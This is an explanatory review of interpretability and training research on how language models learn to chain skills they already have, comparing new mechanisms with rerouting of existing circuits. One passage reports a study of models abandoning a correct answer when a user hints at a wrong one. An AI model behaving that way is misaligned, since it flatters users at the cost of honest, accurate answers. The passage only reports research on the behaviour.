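# Does Composing Known Skills Require New Mechanisms Inside a Neural Network, or Only Rerouting of Existing Ones?

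## What could change inside a network when it learns to chain two skills?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. A model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which gives the model many separate abilities, such as reversing a string or naming the capital of Spain. An atomic skill is an operation that a model can already carry out on its own. Composition means applying one skill to the output of another. If one skill turns x into f(x) and a second turns f(x) into g(f(x)), a model that composes them gets from x to g(f(x)).

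A network that has two skills can't necessarily chain them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with models that could already work out single string transformations, but that needed further training to apply one transformation to the result of another. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models could solve each part of a chained arithmetic problem, but one common kind of training didn't improve their performance on the chain unless earlier training had included some chained examples. So something in the network has to change before the chain works. Training might build new mechanisms or connect existing ones. The connection might also exist already, and training might only change when the network uses it.

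### How a transformer is put together

At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own; every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the attention part turns it into h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP part then turns that into h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). Because components only add to the stream, what one writes stays available to every later layer unless another component cancels it.

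Attention heads move information between positions. A head scores the positions so far for relevance to the current one, converts the scores into proportions, and copies a mix of what those positions hold in those proportions. Separate sets of weights determine where a head reads and what it copies, so training can change one without the other. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position by itself. It expands the position's vector into a larger number of units, applies a nonlinear function, and writes the result back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the usual division of labour, in which heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

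Two components many layers apart can be connected because both use the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues measure the connection by multiplying the weights with which the earlier component writes by the weights with which the later one reads. If the product, which they call "virtual weights", is close to zero, the later component picks up almost nothing from the earlier one, even though the information is in the stream. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) describes three forms the connection can take when the later component is an attention head. The earlier output can change what the head looks for, how well each position matches that search, or the content the head carries across. Elhage and colleagues studied only models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they name their poor understanding of MLPs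 as a major weakness. This gap matters for studying composition because stored facts seem to be largely in MLPs.

A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the values it computes while processing a text) that stands for some property, such as "the number here is 3". Networks probably represent more features than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap. This is called superposition. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges.

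The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence using two attention heads, neither of which can do it alone. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. The earlier head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C also holds a trace of B. At the second B, the later head attends to the position with that trace and copies C.

### Ablation and patching

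Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. Ablation removes its contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces its activation with one saved from a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component handles information about which landmark it is. Ablation is less specific, because it also removes whatever else the component contributes, such as the information that the sentence is in English.

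Patching activations from a run that gives the wrong answer into a run that gives the right one shows which components the behaviour depends on. Patching in the other direction shows which components are enough to restore it, and these can be different. Path patching is a finer version that changes only the signal from one chosen component to another, leaving the first component's other connections untouched. It is the most useful tool for studying composition because it tests a single connection.

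Results from any of these methods should be interpreted carefully. Some networks contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. An ablated component can therefore look much less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one finding in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Circuits are also rarely complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

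### Training on examples and training on rewards

Research on composition often uses two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model trains on example answers, and each step makes the tokens of the example more likely. In the kind of reinforcement learning (RL) discussed here, the model produces its own attempts and a program checks the final answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on RL for language models, compares SFT to copying a path and RL to attempting one and getting a grade. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are 0 and there is no success to reinforce. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) observed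 this in small models that performed every separate step reliably but could fail to improve when no attempt during training reached a complete solution.

Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, is the usual measure of what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it usually does. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will nearly always fail on a single try, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. However, a model can also succeed by luck. If a problem has only three possible answers, pure guessing succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 98% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading an untuned model's written reasoning on 25 hard arithmetic problems that it had rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

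### Four ways from red to fox

Suppose a model stores two tables. Table f maps red to 3, blue to 5 and green to 8. Table g maps 3 to fox, 5 to owl and 8 to hen. The model correctly gives the number for red or the animal for 3, but fails to give the animal for red. Training then covers two composed cases, red to fox and blue to owl, but not green to hen. Afterwards the model answers "fox" for red without first writing down the 3.

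The network receives a reward of 1 for "fox" however it arrived at that answer, and an example answer doesn't specify how to reach it either. At least four different changes inside the network would produce the right answer. Three tests help tell them apart: asking for the animal of green, ablating the components that hold f, and editing a single entry of g so that 3 gives "wolf".

Training could create a new table that maps red directly to fox. It has no entry for green, so the model can only guess when given green. The table doesn't use f or g, so the model still outputs "fox" after we ablate f's components or edit g. But the new table might share an MLP layer with f, in which case a crude ablation would destroy both.

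Training could instead make a new connection from f's output to g's input. Before training, g responds to a 3 in the prompt, while f writes its result in a form suited to being the answer, and the virtual weights between the two are near zero. Training might turn g's reading weights towards the direction in which f writes, or it might train a head to carry f's result to the position where g reads. The model then answers "hen" for green, although no training example paired them. Ablating f's components breaks the answer for red, and after the edit to g the model answers "wolf". These results assume that the connection carries any number. If training had fitted it to 3 and 5 separately, it would be another small table and would fail on 8.

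The new connection also requires f to come before g, because information travels only from earlier layers to later ones within a single pass. If g sits in layer 6 and f doesn't produce its 3 until layer 14, no connection can bring the 3 back to g. Training could then place a second copy of g in a later layer, say layer 18. Ablating f still breaks the composed answer. Editing the original g changes the answer to the direct question about 3, but the composed question about red still gives fox, because the copy has kept the old entry. Green gives hen if another colour with the number 8 appeared in the composed examples, because the copy then has an entry for 8. Otherwise, the copy has no entry for 8 and can't supply the answer.

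The last possibility is that the connection from f to g existed from the start but was inactive in this kind of prompt, and training activates it. In that case, green gives hen, ablating f's components breaks the answer, and the edit to g turns fox into wolf.

| What training did | Animal of green | Red, with f's components ablated | Red, after editing g so that 3 gives wolf | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
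| Wrote a new table from red to fox | a guess | fox | fox | new mechanism |
| Made a new connection from f to g | hen | fails | wolf | rerouting |
| Put a second copy of g in a later layer | hen only if 8 was a middle step in training | fails | fox | disputed |
| Switched on an existing connection | hen | fails | wolf | rerouting |

The last column uses two working definitions. A new mechanism is a computation that no component or circuit performed before training. Rerouting changes which existing components act on which information, but not the functions those components compute. The new table is a new mechanism because nothing in the network mapped colours directly to animals before training. The new connection and the switched-on connection are both rerouting. The switched-on connection is the mildest form because the route already existed.

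The second copy of g fits neither definition well. The network could already turn 3 into fox, so the computation isn't new. But layer 18 did not perform it before, so it is hard to say that the components still compute the same functions. Whether the copy counts as new depends on whether we count functions or parts. It also depends on when the copy appeared. If ordinary pretraining had already left one in a late layer, using it for composition would be rerouting.

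That last case is realistic, because people have run the edit test on real models. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model edited so that the capital of Spain is Hartford. The model answers "Hartford" to the direct question, but it still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deeper layers that keep the old fact.

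He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. When they edited the second fact of a two-step question in layer 5, the model answered the direct question correctly 79.7% of the time but the two-step question only 3.9% of the time. Writing the same edit into six layers raised the two-step figure to 39.8%. Some of that gain may be spurious, because heavily edited models tend to give the new fact whatever the question, and accuracy on the unedited first fact fell from 74.9% to 50.1%. Still, an edit that changes the direct answer but not the two-step answer is what we would expect if the model had a second copy of the fact, rather than a single shared table.

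The three tests in the table also can't separate a new connection from an existing one that training switched on, because both give the same results. The only way to tell them apart is to look at the network before this training. If a prompt or a small change to the activations already gets the model to compose the skills, the connection was there.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, did this kind of work on a behaviour unrelated to composition, the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. Much of this behaviour runs through a few attention heads that exist before any assistant training. In the chat format, Llama-3.1-8B without assistant training gave in to the hint on 22% of test questions. Placing eight unrelated dialogue turns before the question raised that to 69%, with no change to the weights. Fine-tuning on about 200 generic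 examples, none containing a hint, raised the rate to that of a model trained on 939,000. So little unrelated material seems much more likely to have activated an existing circuit than to have built a new one.

Gupta and colleagues also tested routing directly. They took two models, one from before a final stage of RL and one from after, and made each use the other's attention patterns in six middle layers while keeping its own weights. This changed only where the heads read from, but it moved each model's susceptibility to a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other's level. The same swap would be a good test for composition. Earlier work had given reason to expect results like these. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically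 adds a thin "wrapper" over them.

A more direct approach is to count components. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, some needing one rule and others composing several. They measured what share of the components in the circuit for a composed proof lay outside the circuits for the single rules. The training conditions with the largest gains from RL on composed proofs also had the largest share of these extra components. Ablating the extra components in one RL-trained model hurt its performance on composed proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs.

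This is good evidence that composition used parts that the atomic skills did not, but it isn't yet evidence of a new mechanism in the sense defined above. In the toy example, the extra part could be a table from red to fox, but it could equally be a second copy of g or a head that only carries the 3 from f to g. The count also depends on the method. When Sheng and Fu compared the most important heads of two models, the overlap was high when they broke ties by a fixed rule and much lower when they broke them at random.

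The dispute over whether RL teaches models new abilities or elicits old ones has relied mostly on scores. Yue and colleagues found that untuned models overtake their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts, while Yuan and colleagues found that RL produces compositions the model had never seen. Both sides could be partly right if training connects f to g without changing either. Checking this requires identifying which of the four changes took place, which can't be done from scores alone.

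## What do models learn from training on compositions, judged by their answers?

A model's scores can limit what its circuit could be, though they can't identify it. If a model is trained to chain some functions and can then chain others it never saw together in training, it can't simply have memorised a table of answers. Several groups have built tasks to test this. Most are artificial, because in ordinary maths or coding nobody knows which combinations a model already saw in pretraining.

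### Twenty-five string functions

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by removing its vowels or doubling every letter, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught these functions to the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At first, each prompt included a function's code, and the model had to work out the output for a random string of 3 to 10 letters. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. After that, prompts gave only a function's name, so the model had to remember what the function does.

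In the second stage, one copy of the model received RL on single functions and another received RL on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The tests used only functions left out of the training pairs. The model had already learned each of these functions, but RL had not trained it to compose them.

RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on deeper compositions. RL on pairs brought accuracy on held-out pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy from about 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although training included no chains longer than two. An earlier set of maths tests, *OMEGA* (2025), had shown that RL on separate skills doesn't reliably carry over to problems that need both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of composed problems in that training, and their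 own results from training on single functions support this explanation.

Accuracy falls with depth faster than it would if each step succeeded independently. In that case, 64% on pairs would imply 80% per step and 51% on chains of three. One likely reason is that each function changes the string the next one receives. After one function has doubled every letter or put brackets around it, the next has to work on a longer and stranger input than any the model saw while learning that function.

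The training method mattered as much as the problems. Yuan and colleagues also let the model attempt the same pairs, kept its correct solutions, trained it to predict them token by token, and repeated this for several rounds. The model reached only 15% on held-out pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. This comparison with RL doesn't isolate a single cause, because RL both made failed attempts less likely and drew fresh attempts at every update instead of once per round.

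The most surprising result is that RL on string functions improved performance on Countdown, a different task on which the model received no RL. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model with only basic Countdown training solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. Adding RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, while adding RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. Without the basic Countdown training, RL on string functions didn't help.

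A table of string answers could not help with arithmetic, so the model must have learned something more general. That may be something ordinary, such as continuing after the first step.

### The models wrote out their steps

The model wrote out its intermediate steps instead of composing silently, which affects what these results can show about the network. The prompts asked it to reason, responses could run to 8,192 tokens, and the published examples contain the intermediate strings.

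In one test, the model had to remove the vowels from "htoek", double each remaining letter and then alternate between lower and upper case. The correct sequence is htk, hhttkk, hHtTkK. Before RL on pairs of functions, the model applied only the last function to the original string and stopped at hToEk. After this training, it wrote htk, mistakenly doubled the letters of the original string, then went back and reached hHtTkK.

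When the model applies the second function, it has already written down the input. Doubling the letters of a written "htk" is almost the same task that the model learned in the first stage. The new part is working out the order of the functions, choosing the right string for each one and continuing until none is left. Trace-level routing is the choice of which earlier result to use in the next step, when that choice is visible in the written steps. It's distinct from routing inside the network. Here the model can read the earlier result back, whereas in the example of red and fox it never wrote down the 3, so the network had to pass that number on internally.

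The errors also suggest that the model learned mainly to handle the chain. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify its responses to chains of three functions. Without RL on pairs, the model ignored the composition in more than half of the responses and misread its structure in more than 35%. After RL on pairs, it never ignored the composition, and its most common failure was a mistake inside a single function.

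The first stage may have caused part of the problem that the second stage solved. Its 116,000 examples all stop after one function, which may have taught the model to do the same. The choice of functions is a smaller concern. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which reuses the task, drops functions that duplicate others or leave most inputs unchanged. If a function leaves most inputs unchanged, a model can often skip it and still give the right answer.

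### Facts from memory and facts from the prompt

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of composition. They invented thousands of people and trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on biographies of some of them. Other facts appeared only in the prompt. The two skills were answering questions from memory and answering them from the prompt, and the composed task needed both. For example, to find the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new editor, the model might read the editor's name in the prompt and recall the partner from training. Here too, the models wrote out their reasoning.

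The tests had three levels of novelty: relation sequences the model had practised, new sequences of familiar relations, and sequences with a relation that appeared in no practice question.

| Fine-tuning | Practised sequences | New sequences | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| The composed task | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model learned to recombine relations, but only those it had practised. Cheng and colleagues interpret the second row as rote memorisation, which seems too strong because a model that had only memorised sequences wouldn't get 76% on new ones.

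Both models then underwent RL on the composed task. The model that had learned the separate skills improved a lot at all three levels, while the other gained almost nothing. The starting score doesn't explain this, because models fine-tuned on a small share of the composed data started with about the same score as the separate-skills model and barely improved. Models with only one of the two skills didn't generalise well after RL.

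Cheng and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after RL, for up to 512 attempts. For the model trained on the composed task, the two scores were equal by about 32 attempts, so RL had mostly made existing solutions more likely. The model with the separate skills still scored clearly higher after RL than before it, even at 512 attempts. They conclude that RL "synthesizes" new skills when the model already has the separate skills, and otherwise only amplifies existing behaviour.

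However, their separate skills aren't single operations, because the questions for each skill already involved chains of two to five facts. The model had therefore practised chaining facts from memory and chaining facts from the prompt, but not switching between the two. It could already switch some of the time, as the first row shows.

Switching also took few examples to learn. Fifty composed examples noticeably improved the model that already had the separate skills, whether Cheng and colleagues used RL or fine-tuning. RL also changed the type and position of the model's first mistake on questions it got wrong both before and after training. Before RL, 86% of these first mistakes involved a fact in the prompt, typically early in the chain. After RL, 70% involved a fact from memory, typically near the end.

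### Training skills and routing separately

If models learn trace-level routing as something separate from the skills, it should be possible to train one without the other. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, using 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions and ten routing patterns. For example, the third step receives only the first step's result in one pattern and the results of both earlier steps in another.

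In one experiment, RL on whole chains of functions improved a model's performance on longer chains far more than RL on the parts did. The model, which had been fine-tuned on written solutions to chains of three functions, initially solved 4.8% of unfamiliar chains of four. It solved 14.8% after 300 steps of RL on single functions and routing patterns, and 42.6% after the same amount of RL on chains of three instead. In a related experiment, models that had trained only on chains of three could also apply single functions, and RL on chains improved their accuracy on these by 43.7 percentage points.

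Kong and colleagues then withheld eight functions from RL, although the earlier fine-tuning had included them. Accuracy fell on chains containing those functions. Adding the missing functions back one at a time, outside any chain, improved accuracy on deeper chains only a little, while adding chains that contained them recovered much of the lost accuracy. Withholding a routing pattern had a similar effect. Adding shorter chains that used the missing pattern restored accuracy better than adding longer ones, perhaps because the pattern is easier to pick out in shorter chains.

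This counts slightly against the idea that RL teaches one general ability to compose, since a connection that carries any result to any function shouldn't need practice with each function. Yuan and colleagues got 64% on pairs of functions that were never composed during RL, so the ability is largely general, but Kong and colleagues' results suggest that some of it is tied to particular functions. Alternatively, the model may need to practice a function on the inputs that arise in the middle of a chain, which practicing the function on its own doesn't supply. In that case, the routing could be fully general, and the weakness would be in the model's skill at the individual function.

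In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that errors accumulate over a chain of operations, and that training on single operations may not cover the states a chain produces. Their experiments used data structures such as arrays and search trees. They trained one model, RL-Atomic, on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another, RL-Compound, on sequences of operations for which it had to give the final state.

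RL-Compound improved on sequences and roughly matched RL-Atomic on single operations. RL-Atomic gained only slightly on sequences that repeated one operation, and little or nothing on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. The gap between the two models was widest on a task that splits into branches and later merges them. Both models could do the single operations almost perfectly, but RL-Atomic's accuracy on the full task quickly fell to near zero as problems grew. RL-Compound did much better, though it also declined sharply. At a merge, the model must find results it wrote down much earlier, so this task requires the most trace-level routing.

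RL-Compound practised more operations than RL-Atomic, because both models trained for the same number of steps but each composed problem contained several operations. That could explain why RL-Compound did well on single operations, but not why RL-Atomic failed at merging even though it performed single operations almost perfectly.

### Why RL sometimes fails to teach composition

*Select and Improve* reports a result that seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, a tension the paper acknowledges. The task was arithmetic on eleven numbers with scrambled names, and each composed problem was a chain of parts, with the answer to one appearing in the next. Fine-tuning had taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve single problems of two to five steps. RL on chains of three to five parts then produced large gains if the fine-tuning data had included some two-part chains, and no gains otherwise.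 The paper concludes that RL can extend composition but doesn't teach it from scratch.

The most likely explanation is that RL had successes to reinforce in Yuan and colleagues' experiment but almost none in *Select and Improve*. Yuan and colleagues used RL on pairs, which their starting model could often solve given many attempts. In *Select and Improve*, even the easiest RL problem had three parts, so the model had to pass on two results correctly to succeed. The paper doesn't report pass@k for these chains before RL, so we can't check this explanation directly.

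Kong and colleagues' theory shows why it would matter. Suppose a share p of attempts include some useful step, such as passing the first result to the second function. Let a be the success rate of attempts with the step, b the success rate of those without it, and s the overall success rate. Among successful attempts, the step is more common than among all attempts by

p(1 − p)(a − b) / s.

If the step appears in 2% of attempts, half of those succeed, and no attempt succeeds without it, then s is 1% and the formula gives 0.98. The step appears in only 2% of all attempts but in 100% of the successful ones, which is a very strong signal. But if p is zero, no successful attempt contains the step, so RL can't reinforce it, however useful it would be.

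Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Three small models learned both almost perfectly. Without any composed examples, none solved any held-out composed problem in 64 attempts. Qu then gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 composed examples before applying the same RL to all copies. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt before and after RL.

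| Composed examples before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The top row reproduces both of the conflicting results. Two models behaved as in *Select and Improve*, while Gemma learned to compose without any composed examples. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which was apparently enough for it to learn from.

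Other differences between the two studies may also have contributed. Yuan and colleagues used a larger model, about 50 times as many RL problems and twice as many attempts at each. *Select and Improve* penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, whereas Yuan and colleagues did not. Llama's pretraining also surely included a great deal of code with nested function calls, so the notation f(g(x)) was familiar to the model even though the function names in Yuan and colleagues' task were new.

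Rewarding only correct answers can't teach a model that never produces one, but the model may still be able to learn the task. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles that it had never solved in 128 attempts. RL that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. They then temporarily gave partial credit, based on the share of test cases a program passed, before returning to the strict reward. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, then abruptly began solving nearly all of them. These puzzles don't test composition specifically, but they show that a model can learn to solve problems it failed on every attempt before training.

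### Which internal changes fit these results

A new table of answers, the first of the four possibilities in the example of red and fox, fits the RL results poorly. A table couldn't give correct answers for functions that RL had never composed, for longer chains or for Countdown. It fits the results of Yuan and colleagues' next-token training better, because that training hardly generalised even to new pairs, although poor generalisation could have other causes.

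The successful cases look more like rerouting. The separate skills had to be there first, a small number of composed examples could be enough, and the remaining errors were mostly in the individual skills. We would expect this if training mainly taught the model to use skills it already had. *Select and Improve* gives a particularly clear example from outside composition. A model that had learned to solve problems both forwards and backwards initially chose between the two methods at random. Within about 40 steps, RL taught it to match the method to the problem.

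But trace-level routing could come from either rerouting or a new mechanism inside the network. To choose the right string on the page, a model has to work out which function is innermost and keep track of which ones it has already applied. Training might redirect existing heads to do this, or it might build a new circuit for reading nested expressions, and the written steps would be the same either way. By the definitions used so far, the new circuit would count as a new mechanism, even though it only routes.

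These studies also provide little evidence about the third possibility, a second copy of g in a later layer, because the models write down their intermediate results. A written result enters the network again at the first layer, so the original g can use it and the model doesn't need a second copy.

Pass@k also can't show whether RL taught a new skill. Yuan and colleagues found that the lead from RL shrank with more attempts on single functions and pairs but grew on deeper chains. On chains of five, it went from 4 percentage points on one attempt to about 25 at 1,024 attempts. They call this clear evidence of a new skill, but a much smaller change could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model applies every function perfectly but passes a result on to the next function only 5% of the time. It solves a pair in 5% of attempts, so it almost certainly succeeds at least once in 1,024. A chain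 of five needs four hand-overs, so about six attempts in a million succeed, and 1,024 attempts include a success only 0.6% of the time. If training raises the chance of a hand-over from 5% to 90%, the model solves 66% of chains of five on the first try, even though training only made it do more often what it could already do.

Success at a composed task doesn't show that the model is using the same skill it would use to perform an operation alone. Some of Qu's models learned the second operation only from composed examples. After 300 of these, they sometimes used it correctly within a chain but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. The chain may rely on a separate version of the operation. Or there may be only one version, and a request for a single operation may trigger the other operation, because that was the only one these models had practised alone. Telling these explanations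 apart would require finding the components that perform the operation in each setting. Cheng and colleagues propose a similar next step for their own task, which is to locate the attention heads that retrieve facts from memory and from the prompt and find out how RL recombines them.

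## Does writing out the steps let a model compose with what it already has?

If a model writes down the 3 while getting from red to fox, it doesn't need an internal connection from f to g. The 3 comes back in at the first layer as a token, just as it does when a user asks which animal goes with 3, so the weights that perform g alone can perform it here too. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes chain of thought as moving hidden computation into a visible sequence of tokens that the model can reuse.

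The argument assumes that the model computes the first result when it writes it and then uses what it wrote. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tests the first assumption on small arithmetic problems in which a model works out b and then a, with answers such as "b = 5, a = 6". Replacing the activations at the end of b's equation with those from another problem made the model write the other problem's b in 96% of cases. Replacing only the part that represents a digit copied from the equation worked just as often, while replacing the rest of the representation of b worked in 2%. So the model copied digits from the equation and computed b only when it wrote it.

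The second assumption can fail, because a model's answer may not depend on the steps it wrote. We could check this in the toy example by changing the written 3 to a 5. If the answer depends on the written steps, it should then be "owl".

### What each pass has to do

A third table, h, maps fox to den, owl to tree and hen to coop. The prompt contains the colour red and an instruction to apply f, then g, then h. If every result is a single token, the model needs four passes.

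| Pass | Written so far | Current value | Next function | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | red | f | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | g | fox |
| 3 | 3, fox | fox | h | den |
| 4 | 3, fox, den | den | none left | stop |

Only the step from the current value to the output uses the three tables. The rest is control, which means finding the current value, finding the next function and stopping at the right point. The current value is easy to find here, because after the first pass it is always the latest token. The next function is harder to find, because after writing "fox" the model has to detect that it has used two functions and select the third in the list.

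### Attention picks the function and the MLP applies it

An early experiment compared written and silent composition directly. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on strings of six symbols. Each prompt named five functions, and each function replaced every symbol with another using a fixed table. Each position in the list could hold one of four functions or one that changed nothing, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. Some models learned to write the string after each function, and others to write only the final string.

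Models that wrote out every step handled nearly all 3,125 chains of functions after training on 100 or fewer, while models that answered directly failed on new chains even after training on 2,000. Ramesh and colleagues point out that a model answering directly has to apply all the functions in the right order in a single pass, which may require copies of the same function in several layers.

Direct answers did work when one function in the pair replaced symbols and the other reordered them. Training on 250 of the 625 pairs was enough for the network to handle the rest. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this is because the two functions act on different properties of the string. It probably also helps that the functions give the same result in either order, so the network doesn't have to apply one before the other.

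They also show how a one-layer transformer could do the step-by-step task. Attention uses position to find the token that names the current function and copies it to where the model is writing. The MLP takes that name and the current symbol and outputs the new symbol. The model writes the new symbol down, and the process repeats. A trained one-layer model behaved much like this, attending to the name of the current function and to the symbol it applied to. In deeper models, the correct output became readable after MLP layers and rarely after attention layers. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) also found that MLP neurons in late layers are central to tracking the current state.

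However, models trained only on single functions didn't compose them, even when they wrote out every step. Their training had covered the format, because each prompt filled the other four places with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. But it had never required them to choose between two functions that both changed their input.

The order of the functions also mattered. In the main experiment, each function appeared only at its own place in the list. Accuracy fell as Ramesh and colleagues moved more functions to other places, and adding some reordered chains to the training data only partly fixed this. If the models treated a written result as an ordinary input, it wouldn't matter whether a function came second or fourth. These models seem to have tied the choice of function, or the function itself, partly to its place.

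### Reinforcement learning with the skills frozen

Ramesh and colleagues' models learned the functions and the control together. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by analysing a one-layer transformer with a frozen MLP that already performs each individual step almost perfectly. The prompt lists L operations. The model starts from a given state, writes the new state after each operation, and receives a reward of 1 only if the last state is correct. RL can change only how much weight the attention layer gives each position. At first, attention spreads evenly over all the operations, so on long chains the MLP receives a mixture of them and the model's answers are close to guesses.

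RL provably solves this task for chains up to a certain fixed length. Attention converges to the right operation at every step, and the success rate approaches 100%. The MLP stays the same, so the improvement comes entirely from rerouting. The theorem shows that changing the routing can be enough, though not that real training works this way.

Long chains are a problem because of how the reward shrinks. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated state, and let d be the number of possible states. Once attention has begun to favour the right operation, the success rate is approximately

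1/d + (1 − 1/d)Δᴸ,

and the strength of the training signal is proportional to Δᴸ(1 − Δ). If Δ is 0.5, this last quantity is about 0.016 for a chain of 5 and about 10⁻¹⁴ for a chain of 45. In practice the gap is even wider, because a longer prompt spreads attention over more operations and makes Δ smaller.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem by correcting every written state. RL can avoid it by training on a mixture of chain lengths, because short chains sharpen attention until the model starts to succeed on slightly longer ones. In an experiment that froze the MLP, RL learned chains of length 5 but stalled on chains of length 15 or 45. When all three lengths were trained together, the model progressed from the shortest to the longest. Training on lengths 5 and 35 together left the success rate at 35 near zero, because the jump was too large. This may be another reason RL on three-part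 chains failed in *Select and Improve*.

The theory covers only part of the control in the table above. The current state reaches the MLP automatically, and the problem fixes in advance where the model writes states and how many it writes. Each writing position also has a fixed partner in the prompt. Attention only has to learn these pairings, so the model never has to count or determine when to stop.

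The format also forces the model to write its intermediate states. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can learn to write steps when only its final answer is rewarded. Their task is to follow a path through a graph, which their simplified one-layer transformer can't do in a single pass. They prove that the model learns to write the path one point at a time, and that this method extends to longer paths, if the training data has enough easy examples. As the share of easy examples approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible.

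### From two steps to many

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on very short chains can be enough for a transformer to solve long ones. The one-layer model reads statements such as x₁ = g₁(x₀) and x₂ = g₂(x₁), where each g is an action, together with the value of x₀. It then writes the value of each variable in turn. The MLP first learns what each action does from one-step problems, and is then frozen while attention trains on two-step problems.

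For some tasks, the resulting model is almost perfectly accurate on chains of up to about dᶜ steps, where d is now the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The MLP does the same computation at every step, however long the chain is. Only attending to the right statement gets harder, because a longer prompt contains more irrelevant statements and each receives a little attention. If two-step training makes that amount small enough, the model can remain accurate with many more statements.

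How small the leak becomes depends on the task. If the actions are rotations of a clock face, exactly one rotation takes 2 to 5, so a model that attends to the wrong statement will usually get the wrong answer, and training will correct it. If the actions are instead all the ways of rearranging five objects, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move the object in second place to fifth, so a randomly chosen wrong statement gives the right answer a fifth of the time. Training can then leave some of the leak in place, and the proof guarantees success only on chains twice as long as those in training. The model can still learn to handle longer chains by labelling chains of double the length and training on its own answers. Each round doubles the length again, up to the longest chain the setting allows.

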